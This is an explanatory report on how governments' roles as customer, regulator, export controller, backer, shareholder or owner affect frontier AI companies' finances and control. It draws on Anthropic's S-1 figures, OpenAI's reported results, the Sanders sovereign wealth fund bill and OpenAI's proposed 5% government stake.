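# How state involvement in frontier AI companies affects their profits, control and investor appeal

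## Background: how frontier AI companies earn money and how states act on them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Private shareholders own most of their stock, but governments buy from them, regulate them, restrict whom they may serve and have lately discussed owning part of them. Each kind of state involvement can affect a developer's revenue and costs, who makes its decisions, and the terms on which investors fund it. These effects depend a good deal on how the business works, and above all on the fact that a developer promises to pay for computers years before it can know whether customers will pay for the models that run on them.

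### What the companies sell

The most familiar product is a monthly subscription to a better chatbot than the free one. OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). OpenAI also sells advertising, which was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Consumers and businesses each account for about half of OpenAI's revenue.

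Businesses often pay by use. They connect a model to their own software, and the developer charges for each token, a fragment of text the model reads or writes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion of $16.28 billion, came from enterprise customers who pay by use. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to move them to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens, but at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

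Governments are also enterprise customers, though their contracts often set a maximum value rather than guarantee a sum. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic now takes in that much in little more than a day, so if government business matters to a developer, it is probably for reasons other than the size of that contract.

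Anthropic has many customers, but much of its revenue comes from or through a few companies. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 11,900 customers each brought it $100,000 or more over the past year. Fried (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it.

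### What they spend it on

Computing capacity is a frontier AI developer's largest cost. The developer needs it to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. The models already on sale earn far more than they cost to run, so whether the company makes a profit in a given quarter depends largely on how much it spends on the next ones. Anthropic has few employees relative to its revenue, which Fried put at $6.6 million per employee, just below Nvidia's figure. Employees are paid partly in shares, however, a cost that Anthropic's "adjusted" profit figures leave out.

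The best figures for Anthropic come from its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator, the SEC, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and added third-quarter figures in an amendment a week later. The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of an S-1, and these quarterly figures are unaudited, but investors can sue over a material misstatement. OpenAI has no such filing, so its numbers are somewhat less reliable. They come from a call with investors, unnamed sources and documents that reporters saw, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

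| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating result | loss of $567 million | adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion (company's total) | $614 billion to 2030 (an analyst's estimate) |

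A margin of −109% means that OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Rijo reported that Anthropic blamed its own, much smaller loss primarily on $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity on multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Anthropic's net loss was far larger than this, at $23.3 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, traced most of it to convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the shares gain value, the company has to record the increase as a loss, although it pays out no cash. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The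 gap between the companies may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Anthropic's total commitments cover purchases and leases over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments that the total excludes. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic must pay about 70% of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Other deals are easier to exit. For example, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

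Public totals for OpenAI's spending differ, mainly because they count different things. According to Fortune (2026), the company told investors early in 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, after earlier talk of more than $1.4 trillion. The estimate in the table comes from Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler, who added up the known contracts, assuming they all go to plan (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). A small tracker in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives a face-value total of $730.4 billion, including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach.

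### Where the capital comes from

OpenAI raises money because it loses money, but Anthropic so far needs it to pay future bills. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of its commitments. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of sales, and customers have promised very little of that money. If growth falls short, investors have to cover the gap.

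Venture funds supplied much of the early money, in tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but companies now raise more than those funds can supply. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power or the chips that provide it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* lists others who joined before the round closed, including Microsoft, BlackRock, Fidelity and individuals who together put in more than $3 billion.

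OpenAI may have raised less than the headline sum of $122 billion. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Patterson and Mallaby disagreed about the company's financial health. Patterson thought it had plenty of access to capital, while Mallaby argued that it had really raised only about a third of the $122 billion.

Foreign sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, have also bought stakes in American frontier developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic.

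Frontier AI companies can also raise money on the public markets. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), then listed on Nasdaq in November. Its IPO price of $83 per share valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has delayed any listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

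A company's valuation determines how much ownership it must give up to raise money. A company worth $1.5 trillion that needs $80 billion must sell about 5% of itself. Issuing the new shares reduces the existing owners' percentage stakes, which is called dilution. If fear of government action halved the company's value, raising the same amount would cause about twice as much dilution.

### Six roles for the state

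A government can act on a frontier AI company as a customer, regulator, export controller, backer, shareholder or owner, listed roughly from the narrowest reach to the widest. Each role first affects the company's revenue and costs, its cost of capital, or its decision rights. Decision rights are the legal power to settle a given question in a company, such as who sits on the board or whether to withhold a product.

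- A customer touches revenue first, by adding sales or taking them away. Contract terms can then press on decision rights: the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after its chief executive refused to remove safeguards from its model, as SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* recounts.
- A regulator touches cost first, since the developer pays for tests, paperwork and delay. Where the rules include release review, meaning government access to a model or testing of it before release, they can also limit the developer's right to choose its own launch date.
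- An export controller touches revenue first, by closing off foreign customers and, through the "deemed export" rule, foreign nationals inside the country. It can reach decision rights quickly: in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare described in an October 2026 analysis of model licensing.
- A backer offers grants, loans, guarantees or help with land and power, and touches the price of capital first, because lenders ask for less when the state would share a loss. Any conditions on the help then add costs or limit decisions.
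- A shareholder holds a government stake, meaning shares or rights to shares, and also touches the price of capital first: free shares for the state dilute everyone else, while a state that pays may reassure other investors. Decision rights depend on the kind of share, and a golden share carries a veto over named decisions whatever its economic size.
- An owner touches decision rights first, since nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state with or without its consent, lets the government appoint whoever runs the company. Revenue, cost and funding then become matters of public policy, and the former investors are left to argue about compensation.

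The order is only rough. The export order took products off the market even though the government owned no shares, while a state that is a minority shareholder may never vote against management. The roles also overlap. Patterson and Mallaby described how the US government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel by buying shares with money left over from a grant program, the CHIPS Act of 2022. Had it given Intel that money as a grant, it would have been a backer instead of a shareholder. State control over a private company can also grow through rules, contracts and pressure without a change in ownership, which is usually called soft nationalization.

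### Why states care

Military use is the most obvious reason for states to get involved. Armed forces want to use the best models without a supplier deciding how. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Governments also worry about cyber capability, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. This gives them a reason to see models early and to limit who abroad may use them, but not obviously a reason to own shares.

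Rivalry with China is behind much of the recent American enthusiasm for government stakes in companies. Patterson and Mallaby cited a count by Jonathan Hillman's team at the Council on Foreign Relations, which found that the US government has announced 30 investments worth $26.7 billion. Many are in semiconductors, critical minerals and other industries where the government fears dependence on foreign supply. Mallaby doubted that this reasoning applies to OpenAI. The United States already has several leading AI developers, and Mallaby thought losing one would probably not matter much.

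Jobs and the distribution of gains are a better reason for public ownership. If AI replaces a lot of human labor, income shifts from people who work to people who own the machines. According to figures Mallaby gave, the top 1% in the United States already own nearly a third of all wealth, and the bottom half own about 2.5%. This concern led to the 2026 proposals for public shareholdings, which range from OpenAI's offer of 5% of its stock to Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time 50% tax, payable in shares. A stake of either size would do little by itself to address cyberattacks, and a release review would not address inequality.

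### Main events, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 2025: The US Defense Department announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- August 2025: The US government agrees to take about 10% of Intel.
- October 2025: OpenAI restructures and commits $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud.
- Late February 2026: The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Donald Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its technology.
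- February 27, 2026: OpenAI announces $110 billion of new investment.
- March 2026: Government lawyers defend the action against Anthropic in a California federal court, as Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports.
- March 2026: OpenAI completes its round at $122 billion.
- May 2026: Anthropic raises $65 billion.
- June 1, 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft S-1.
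- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models, which return on July 1.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI proposes a 5% government stake, and Sanders campaigns for the 50% tax.
- October 26, 2026: Anthropic publishes its S-1.
- November 10, 2026: OpenAI tells investors that quarterly revenue has reached $10 billion.
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq.

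## The case for keeping the state out of ownership

People who oppose government stakes in AI companies think that holding shares would make the companies worse businesses and the government a less honest regulator. They mostly accept that the government will buy from these companies, tax them and punish them for breaking the law. Free-market think tanks in Washington have made the case against stakes in most detail, for example in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and American Action Forum's *AI*. In Congress, NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea* counted at least a dozen Republican offices against stakes. The four main arguments apply with very different force to Senator Sanders's 50% tax and OpenAI's 5% offer.

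### A regulator that owns shares

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to hold back a new OpenAI model for more safety tests, and the delay would cut the company's value by 10%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the government would lose $6.25 billion on paper with a 5% stake and $62.5 billion with a 50% stake. The agency's staff might ignore the loss, but the president and Congress, who choose the agency's head and set its budget, have more reason to notice. In Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, Senator Angus King of Maine called this a "built-in conflict of interest." Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, worry that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the company's valuation.

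Regular payments to voters would make the conflict worse. Sanders's fund would pay out 5% of the average value of its shares each year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026), so a lasting fall in share prices would shrink everyone's check. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that a president would most want high share prices just before an election, even if the companies took risks that taxpayers paid for later. R Street wrongly describes the bill as a tax on receipts, but its argument about elections doesn't depend on that error.

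Some people who share the senator's goals have the same worry. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) expect a public fund that owns Nvidia shares to support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. They think AI billionaires are open to giving up stock because the billionaires expect to gain more from favorable policy in return.

R Street also expects lenders to assume that the government would rescue a company it partly owned. The companies backing much of the American mortgage market stated on their debt that the United States did not guarantee it, but the government rescued them. The expectation of a rescue would make borrowing cheaper for the company, which investors might like, so this part of the argument is about the cost to taxpayers.

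Owning shares in OpenAI would give the government a reason to favor it over its rivals, because a shareholder gains when OpenAI takes a customer from another company. The government already has a financial interest in these companies through the 21% tax on corporate profits, but that tax applies to every company, so the Treasury has little reason to care which one earns the profit. By share of profit alone, OpenAI's offer would change the government's incentives only a little. A 5% stake would raise its claim on each extra dollar of taxable profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents.

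Another answer is to put non-voting shares in an independent fund, so that the people who manage the shares don't also write the rules. This stops a fund manager from giving orders to a regulator, but it does less about Congress and the president, who control both bodies and would take the blame if payments fell. Putting the shares in individual accounts might work better. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored using the shares to seed Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The government would then own nothing, and families would have roughly the same mild interest in AI profits as anyone with a pension, though politicians would still have some reason to please them.

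### Incumbents and newcomers

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Chalfant that the government could "get stuck with one company or two companies" and then find that another had a better product. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat who was open to government ownership, worried that if the Defense Department owns part of one company bidding for a contract, the other bidders may conclude that they will never win.

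A startup could suffer even if every official behaved fairly. American Action Forum expects businesses to start asking which AI supplier has friends in the White House, as well as which has the best product. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) warns that investors would look for signs that the government favors a company, and that startups would have to hire lobbyists. A startup without those signs would then pay more for capital, even if the government never did anything for its rivals.

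The R Street Institute essay draws on the economist Alfred Kahn's account of how regulators come to protect incumbents. Kahn argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance has to rely on the existing companies, and in time comes to see their interests as the public's. President Jimmy Carter later appointed him to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares, and Kahn decided that the only effective cure was to abolish it. But the board didn't own any airlines, so the example is at least as good an argument against the state licensing AI companies as against it owning them.

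If the government took equal stakes in every leading company, which is the natural reply to Rounds, it would still have a reason to favor those companies over others. OpenAI wants other labs to hand over similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). With 5% of each, the government would have little reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, but a price war, or a good model that anyone can download for free, would lower the value of all its shares.

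An investor who owns parts of several competitors may earn more if they compete less, a problem American Action Forum calls common ownership. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and the think tank fears that different directors who all represent the government would have much the same effect. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to coordinate how companies compete, but in *An End to AI Competition?*, American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same goals. A stake without board seats would remove the danger from shared directors. Big fund managers also own shares in competing companies, but unlike the government, they can't pass a law that keeps a newcomer out.

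Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposes government stakes for a different reason. He told Chalfant that big technology companies and big government were close to being the two worst actors in America, and that he would rather break the companies up than combine the two. But he was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund. Such a fund would also own shares, which is hard to reconcile with his objection to stakes unless the fund has no votes or invests well beyond the big technology companies. He seems to object more to government control than to the public getting some of the money.

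### Politics in the boardroom

Private investors may disagree about strategy, but nearly all want the company to make money. A government has other goals, some of them expensive. Under Sanders's bill, the fund's directors would have to promote aims such as worker welfare and environmental sustainability, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company." American Action Forum points out that other shareholders could not sue the directors for doing so.

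According to the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI*, a future administration could require union staff or American-made equipment at government-run data centers, which would probably make them slower to build and more expensive. A president who had promised to lower the cost of living might also press a company to keep its subscription cheap while computing costs rose. The Examiner notes that someone has to decide which sources a model should trust, and that the answer might change with the party in power. R Street thinks this makes AI a worse candidate for public ownership than steel or cars. People use models to form beliefs, so a government with influence over a model's answers would have some influence over what its critics can find out.

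Non-voting shares address the concern about control much better than they address the conflict of interest, because a shareholder with no vote and no director cannot give the company orders. A second analysis from the R Street Institute argues that even minority stakes work as a means of control, but it uses "golden share" for any partial stake. Its clearest cases involve voting or veto rights. France used its votes at the carmaker Renault to defeat the board, and the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. Neither case is strong evidence about how much control a non-voting 5% stake in OpenAI would give the state.

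Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a president could still pressure companies informally, making political demands and calling them stewardship of the public's investment. That seems likely enough, but a president can already apply pressure without shares, as with June's export order against Anthropic. A non-voting stake would give presidents a new excuse for pressure more than new power to apply it. The greater risk is probably that a later Congress adds voting rights to shares the government already holds.

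### The hold-up problem

The fourth argument is about future investment. A hold-up problem arises when one side must make an irreversible investment before the other side decides how much to demand. Training a model is an example, since the developer can't recover the cost if the terms change afterward.

Suppose an investor can spend $100 million to train a model that has an equal chance of being worth $300 million or nothing.

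1. In the first stage, the investor decides whether to pay. The model is worth $150 million on average, so without any government demand the investor goes ahead.
2. In the second stage, the model has succeeded and the government demands half. The $100 million is gone, and half of $300 million is better than nothing, so the investor agrees.

An investor who expects the government to take half the returns expects to get back only $75 million on a $100 million investment, and so never trains the model. The government then gets nothing, although both sides would have done better if it could have credibly promised not to take the returns.

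The size and likelihood of the demand matter a lot. In this example, the investor still goes ahead if the chance of a 50% demand is below two-thirds. Even if a 5% demand were sure to come, the investor would keep $142.5 million, so small stakes stop only projects that were barely worth doing. It also matters whether the government pays for its stake. If it put up half the cost at the start, the investor would spend $50 million to get $75 million and would accept.

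The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the government half of any shares a company issues later, including shares paid to employees, although Sanders calls the 50% tax "one-time." This would make selling shares an expensive way to raise money. Suppose that, after the first transfer, a company is worth $1 billion and its private owners hold half, or $500 million. The company sells $100 million of new shares and gives the Treasury the same number for free. If the new money adds $100 million to the company's value, private shareholders own half of $1.1 billion, or $550 million. The new investor must get $100 million of that, which leaves the original owners with $450 million, $50 million less than before. To break even, they need a project that turns the $100 million into $200 million. The company could avoid this loss by borrowing or by spending its own profits,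 but frontier developers have relied heavily on selling shares.

Smaller companies would have to plan for the tax too. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reported that it would apply to each new AI company once its sales passed a threshold. American Action Forum puts that threshold at $200 million a year. Truth on the Market's *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* calls the general problem "confiscation risk" and expects companies to organize themselves around the threshold rather than what customers want.

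Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the equity tax, give the best defense of the bill on this point in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They argue that one law for everybody is more predictable than private deals with a president. That is true, and investors can plan around a rate they know. But a predictable 50% rate would still stop the project in the example, and no Congress can prevent a later one from raising it. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that demands are already growing, and that the government stakes President Trump took in more than 20 companies made it easier for Sanders to ask for half of the AI industry.

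Sanders cites the oil funds of Norway and Alaska as models. DeHaven replies that those governments already owned or controlled the resources that paid for the funds. Another difference is that somebody has to pay for the next AI model before it exists, whereas oil is in the ground whether or not investors trust the government. This difference is only partial, since oil companies also have to spend money on wells.

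The prospect of a government demand does not seem to have deterred much investment so far. Anthropic's record share sale came five months after Sanders introduced the bill. But investors probably thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and they might behave quite differently if it became likely.

### Compulsory and voluntary transfers

Like the hold-up problem, the constitutional argument is mainly an objection to compulsory transfers. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that taking half a company's stock is confiscation whatever Congress calls it. The Supreme Court has found a taking in a far smaller imposition, a New York law that made a building's owner accept a cable box on the roof.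 Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer with a 1929 case in which the Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That case shows that a tax need not be paid in cash, but the tax gave Maryland no say in running the oyster business, so Somin's argument looks stronger against voting shares than against a purely financial claim.

Critics of voluntary stakes question why a company would give the government shares. Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that a company can refuse freely when the government controls its contracts, antitrust cases and permits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suspect that companies are offering shares in exchange for lighter regulation. Both could be true of the same deal. R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* predicts that companies will spend more time "currying favor with Uncle Sam" and might seek bailouts if an AI bubble bursts.

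Companies and their owners can also give shares to individuals without going through the government. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, reported that SpaceX will give one share to every active account and that Musk will match it. This avoids most of the problems of state ownership, though a company can still hope to win a president's favor by giving generously to accounts named after him.

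### What the state would still do

Opponents of state ownership still support other roles for the government. R Street prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Somin would restrict dangerous uses of AI, particularly in war and surveillance. Huddleston and DeHaven would enforce existing laws against fraud and civil rights abuses, limit the government's use of AI and data, and let agencies and companies agree on voluntary safety frameworks. They would let the government remain a customer, but think the Pentagon should have canceled Anthropic's contract and found another supplier instead of labeling the company a supply-chain risk. They also want Congress to stop agencies from using export controls, purchasing or informal pressure to favor particular companies.

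The think tanks warn that a government with shares in AI companies would be too soft on them, but they mostly want light regulation anyway. R Street also predicts that nationalization would bring extensive reviews and licensing, which seems to contradict the warning about lax rules. Both predictions could be right if the government is lenient with the companies it owns and strict with all others. Someone who wants strict release reviews can accept the argument about conflicts of interest and still reject the rest of the think tanks' program.

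## The case for giving the public a share of the profits

People who want the public to own part of the leading AI companies mostly accept that private companies should build the models. They worry that a few shareholders will collect most of the money if AI replaces a lot of human labor. Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would take half the stock of every AI company above a certain size, with the votes and board seats that come with it, and use the returns to pay citizens. OpenAI prefers a voluntary version, and has talked with the Trump administration about giving the government 5%.

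### Why the public might deserve a share

The most common argument, that the gains from AI should reach everyone, doesn't explain why the government should take stock instead of taxing profits. The best reason to take stock is that some AI companies have no profits yet. OpenAI has none, so a tax on its profits would raise roughly nothing. But 5% of its shares would be worth $62.5 billion now, because investors expect large profits later. Sanders told the Senate on June 1 that his tax would fall on "something that is far more valuable" than profits, according to Thomson Reuters.

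If those profits arrive, an ordinary tax will also collect a share of them. Taking company stock mainly gives the public a stake earlier, and one that clever accounting can't easily shrink. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance advisor quoted by Axios, summed up the opposing view as "JUST. TAX. THEM." Others have suggested a tax on every token, which would raise money even from unprofitable companies, though customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

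Sanders also argues that the public helped make the product. The U.S. Senate bill calls AI "a public resource" that gets its value from people's books, songs, computer code and conversations, and accuses a few "oligarchs" of having essentially stolen this work. Models do learn from such material, and most of the people who produced it received nothing. This supports giving the public a share, but it is a weaker argument for making that share half. Developers also spent many billions of dollars on computing and research, and nobody has a good way to divide a model's value between the training material and the developers' contribution. If writers and artists were the ones wronged, they would seem to have a stronger claim than everyone else, yet the bill promises them nothing extra. The bill would also take half of companies that make chips, which can be made without using this material, though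 Sanders could reply that chipmakers' recent profits depend on models trained on it.

The third argument is about public consent, which Trump and Sanders understand differently. Trump said on June 5 that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're gonna like it better," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Sanders wants people to be able to slow AI down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. People could receive a yearly check, which might make AI more popular, without getting a vote on company decisions, or get a vote without a check. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, are closer to Sanders, arguing that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes.

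### Who the Sanders bill covers

Sanders's office describes the bill as a tax on the largest AI companies, but with a threshold of $200 million a year in gross receipts it would reach many smaller corporations and partnerships. The text lists four kinds of AI business that count toward the threshold:

- AI services, which means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this number each year.
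- AI data centers. A site that can draw more than 20 megawatts counts if it has liquid cooling or racks that use a lot of power, even if it doesn't run AI.
- AI computing infrastructure, such as chips, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers.
- Advanced robotics, which covers machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence from people.

Related companies count as one, so a company couldn't get under the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. Because the first category includes selling models as well as making them, it would probably cover the cloud marketplaces that sell Anthropic's models.

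A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and would owe the tax only on the AI part. Ninety days is very little time for a company such as Google to separate products it has spent years combining. The separated AI company could not share a director with a company outside AI, or enter a joint venture with one.

The separation rules could also cut off some of the developers' funding. They would bar any entity with business outside AI from holding an AI company. Read literally, the ban would force Amazon to give up its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and it might exclude pension funds as well. The drafters probably had parent companies in mind, but the bill doesn't define "hold". The developers have raised so much money from cloud and chip companies that their investors would want this clarified before the rest of the bill took effect.

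### How the bill counts 50 percent

A "50% tax on stock" could mean several things, but the bill requires that the Treasury hold 50% of all the shares after the company has paid. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 new ones to the government. If it issued only 50, equal to half the existing number, the government would hold 50 of 150, or one third.

The owners could also give the government half of a company by handing over half of their existing shares, but American Action Forum points out that the bill rules this out. Issuing new shares dilutes every owner, including employees and small investors, whereas a founder could in principle be the only one to give up existing shares.

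Several other provisions close ways around the tax:

- The company has to issue new shares in each class in proportion, so a founder with special high-vote shares would not keep a majority that way.
- Buying back shares would not reduce the amount that a company owes.
- The tax on later share issues would cover employees' stock even if the company had promised it to them years earlier.
- A company that underpays would face a penalty based on a 60% government holding instead of 50%.

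If the government ends up with a fraction *s* of the company and pays nothing, the other owners keep 1 − *s*. To be no worse off, they need the company to be worth 1/(1 − *s*) times what it was before, a rise of *s*/(1 − *s*). That is also the number of new shares the company has to issue for each existing one to give the government its stake.

| Government's share after the issue | New shares per 100 existing | Rise in value at which other owners break even |
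| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.3 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1 | 11.1% |
| 33.3% | 50 | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 100% |
| 60% | 150 | 150% |

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake in OpenAI would have to add about $66 billion to the company's value for existing shareholders to break even. Under the Sanders bill, an Anthropic share bought for $83 in the public offering would be worth $41.50 if the company's valuation stayed the same, and its owner would break even only if that valuation doubled from $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion.

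The government's stake has to cause the rise. A fast-growing developer could gain 5.3% in value fairly quickly, but the owners would have had that growth anyway. A friendly government could plausibly add 5% to the value of an AI company, but it is very hard to see how a government that owned half of the company, and had told its directors to put other goals ahead of profit, would double that value.

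### What citizens would receive

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A payout of 5% a year would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Most of the fund's value would have to come from stakes in chipmakers, cloud companies and other suppliers, because even at their latest valuations, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic are together worth only about $1.4 trillion.

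The bill authorizes Congress to spend the 5% but doesn't guarantee anyone a check. Congress would decide how much to pay out directly and how much to spend on health care, education, housing and the environment. Payments could also vary a lot from year to year. The bill's findings list Alaska's oil dividend at $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

A bigger problem is where the cash would come from. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mueller that AI companies probably won't pay normal dividends "for a very long time." Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at its IPO price, and a 5% dividend on that half would be $37.5 billion a year. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half, so Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year, which is more than its entire annual revenue of about $68 billion at the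 third quarter's pace.

The fund could sell shares instead, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. Raising $350 billion a year would require selling more than four times as much stock each year as Anthropic sold in its record offering. This would probably push prices down, and it would shrink the public's stake. For the first few years, then, the $1,000 figure looks more like a measure of the fund's size than a payment people could count on.

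If the companies fell in value, the public's fund would take half the loss and its payments would fall, even though the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares. Sanders's office, however, says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, which answers part of the think tanks' worry about bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere.

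Reason (2026) objects that Sanders undermines the bill's own purpose by letting directors act against a company's financial interests, since a company run that way will have less wealth to share. The objection seems right about the checks. The bill tells the fund's managers to protect "financial solvency," which is a much weaker requirement than profit. Someone who mainly wants the power to stop a dangerous model may accept a smaller check, but the $7 trillion estimate doesn't account for any profit lost this way.

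The seven commissioners running the fund would be fairly independent of the president, at least on paper. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Sanders's office says Congress would supply a bipartisan list of names, but under the bill's text, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the House speaker three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that controlled both chambers would choose all the candidates.

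The U.S. Senate referred the bill to a committee on June 18, the day Sanders introduced it, and had taken no further action by August. Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and Sanders will have to introduce it again.

### OpenAI's offer and its reception

OpenAI had the idea before Sanders did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised it with Trump early in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). In April 2026, the company published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund." Altman then asked to meet Sanders, which Cappelletti and Kim (2026) called a surprising overture. Altman supported the principle but not the 50% figure, Euronews (2026) reported.

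On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

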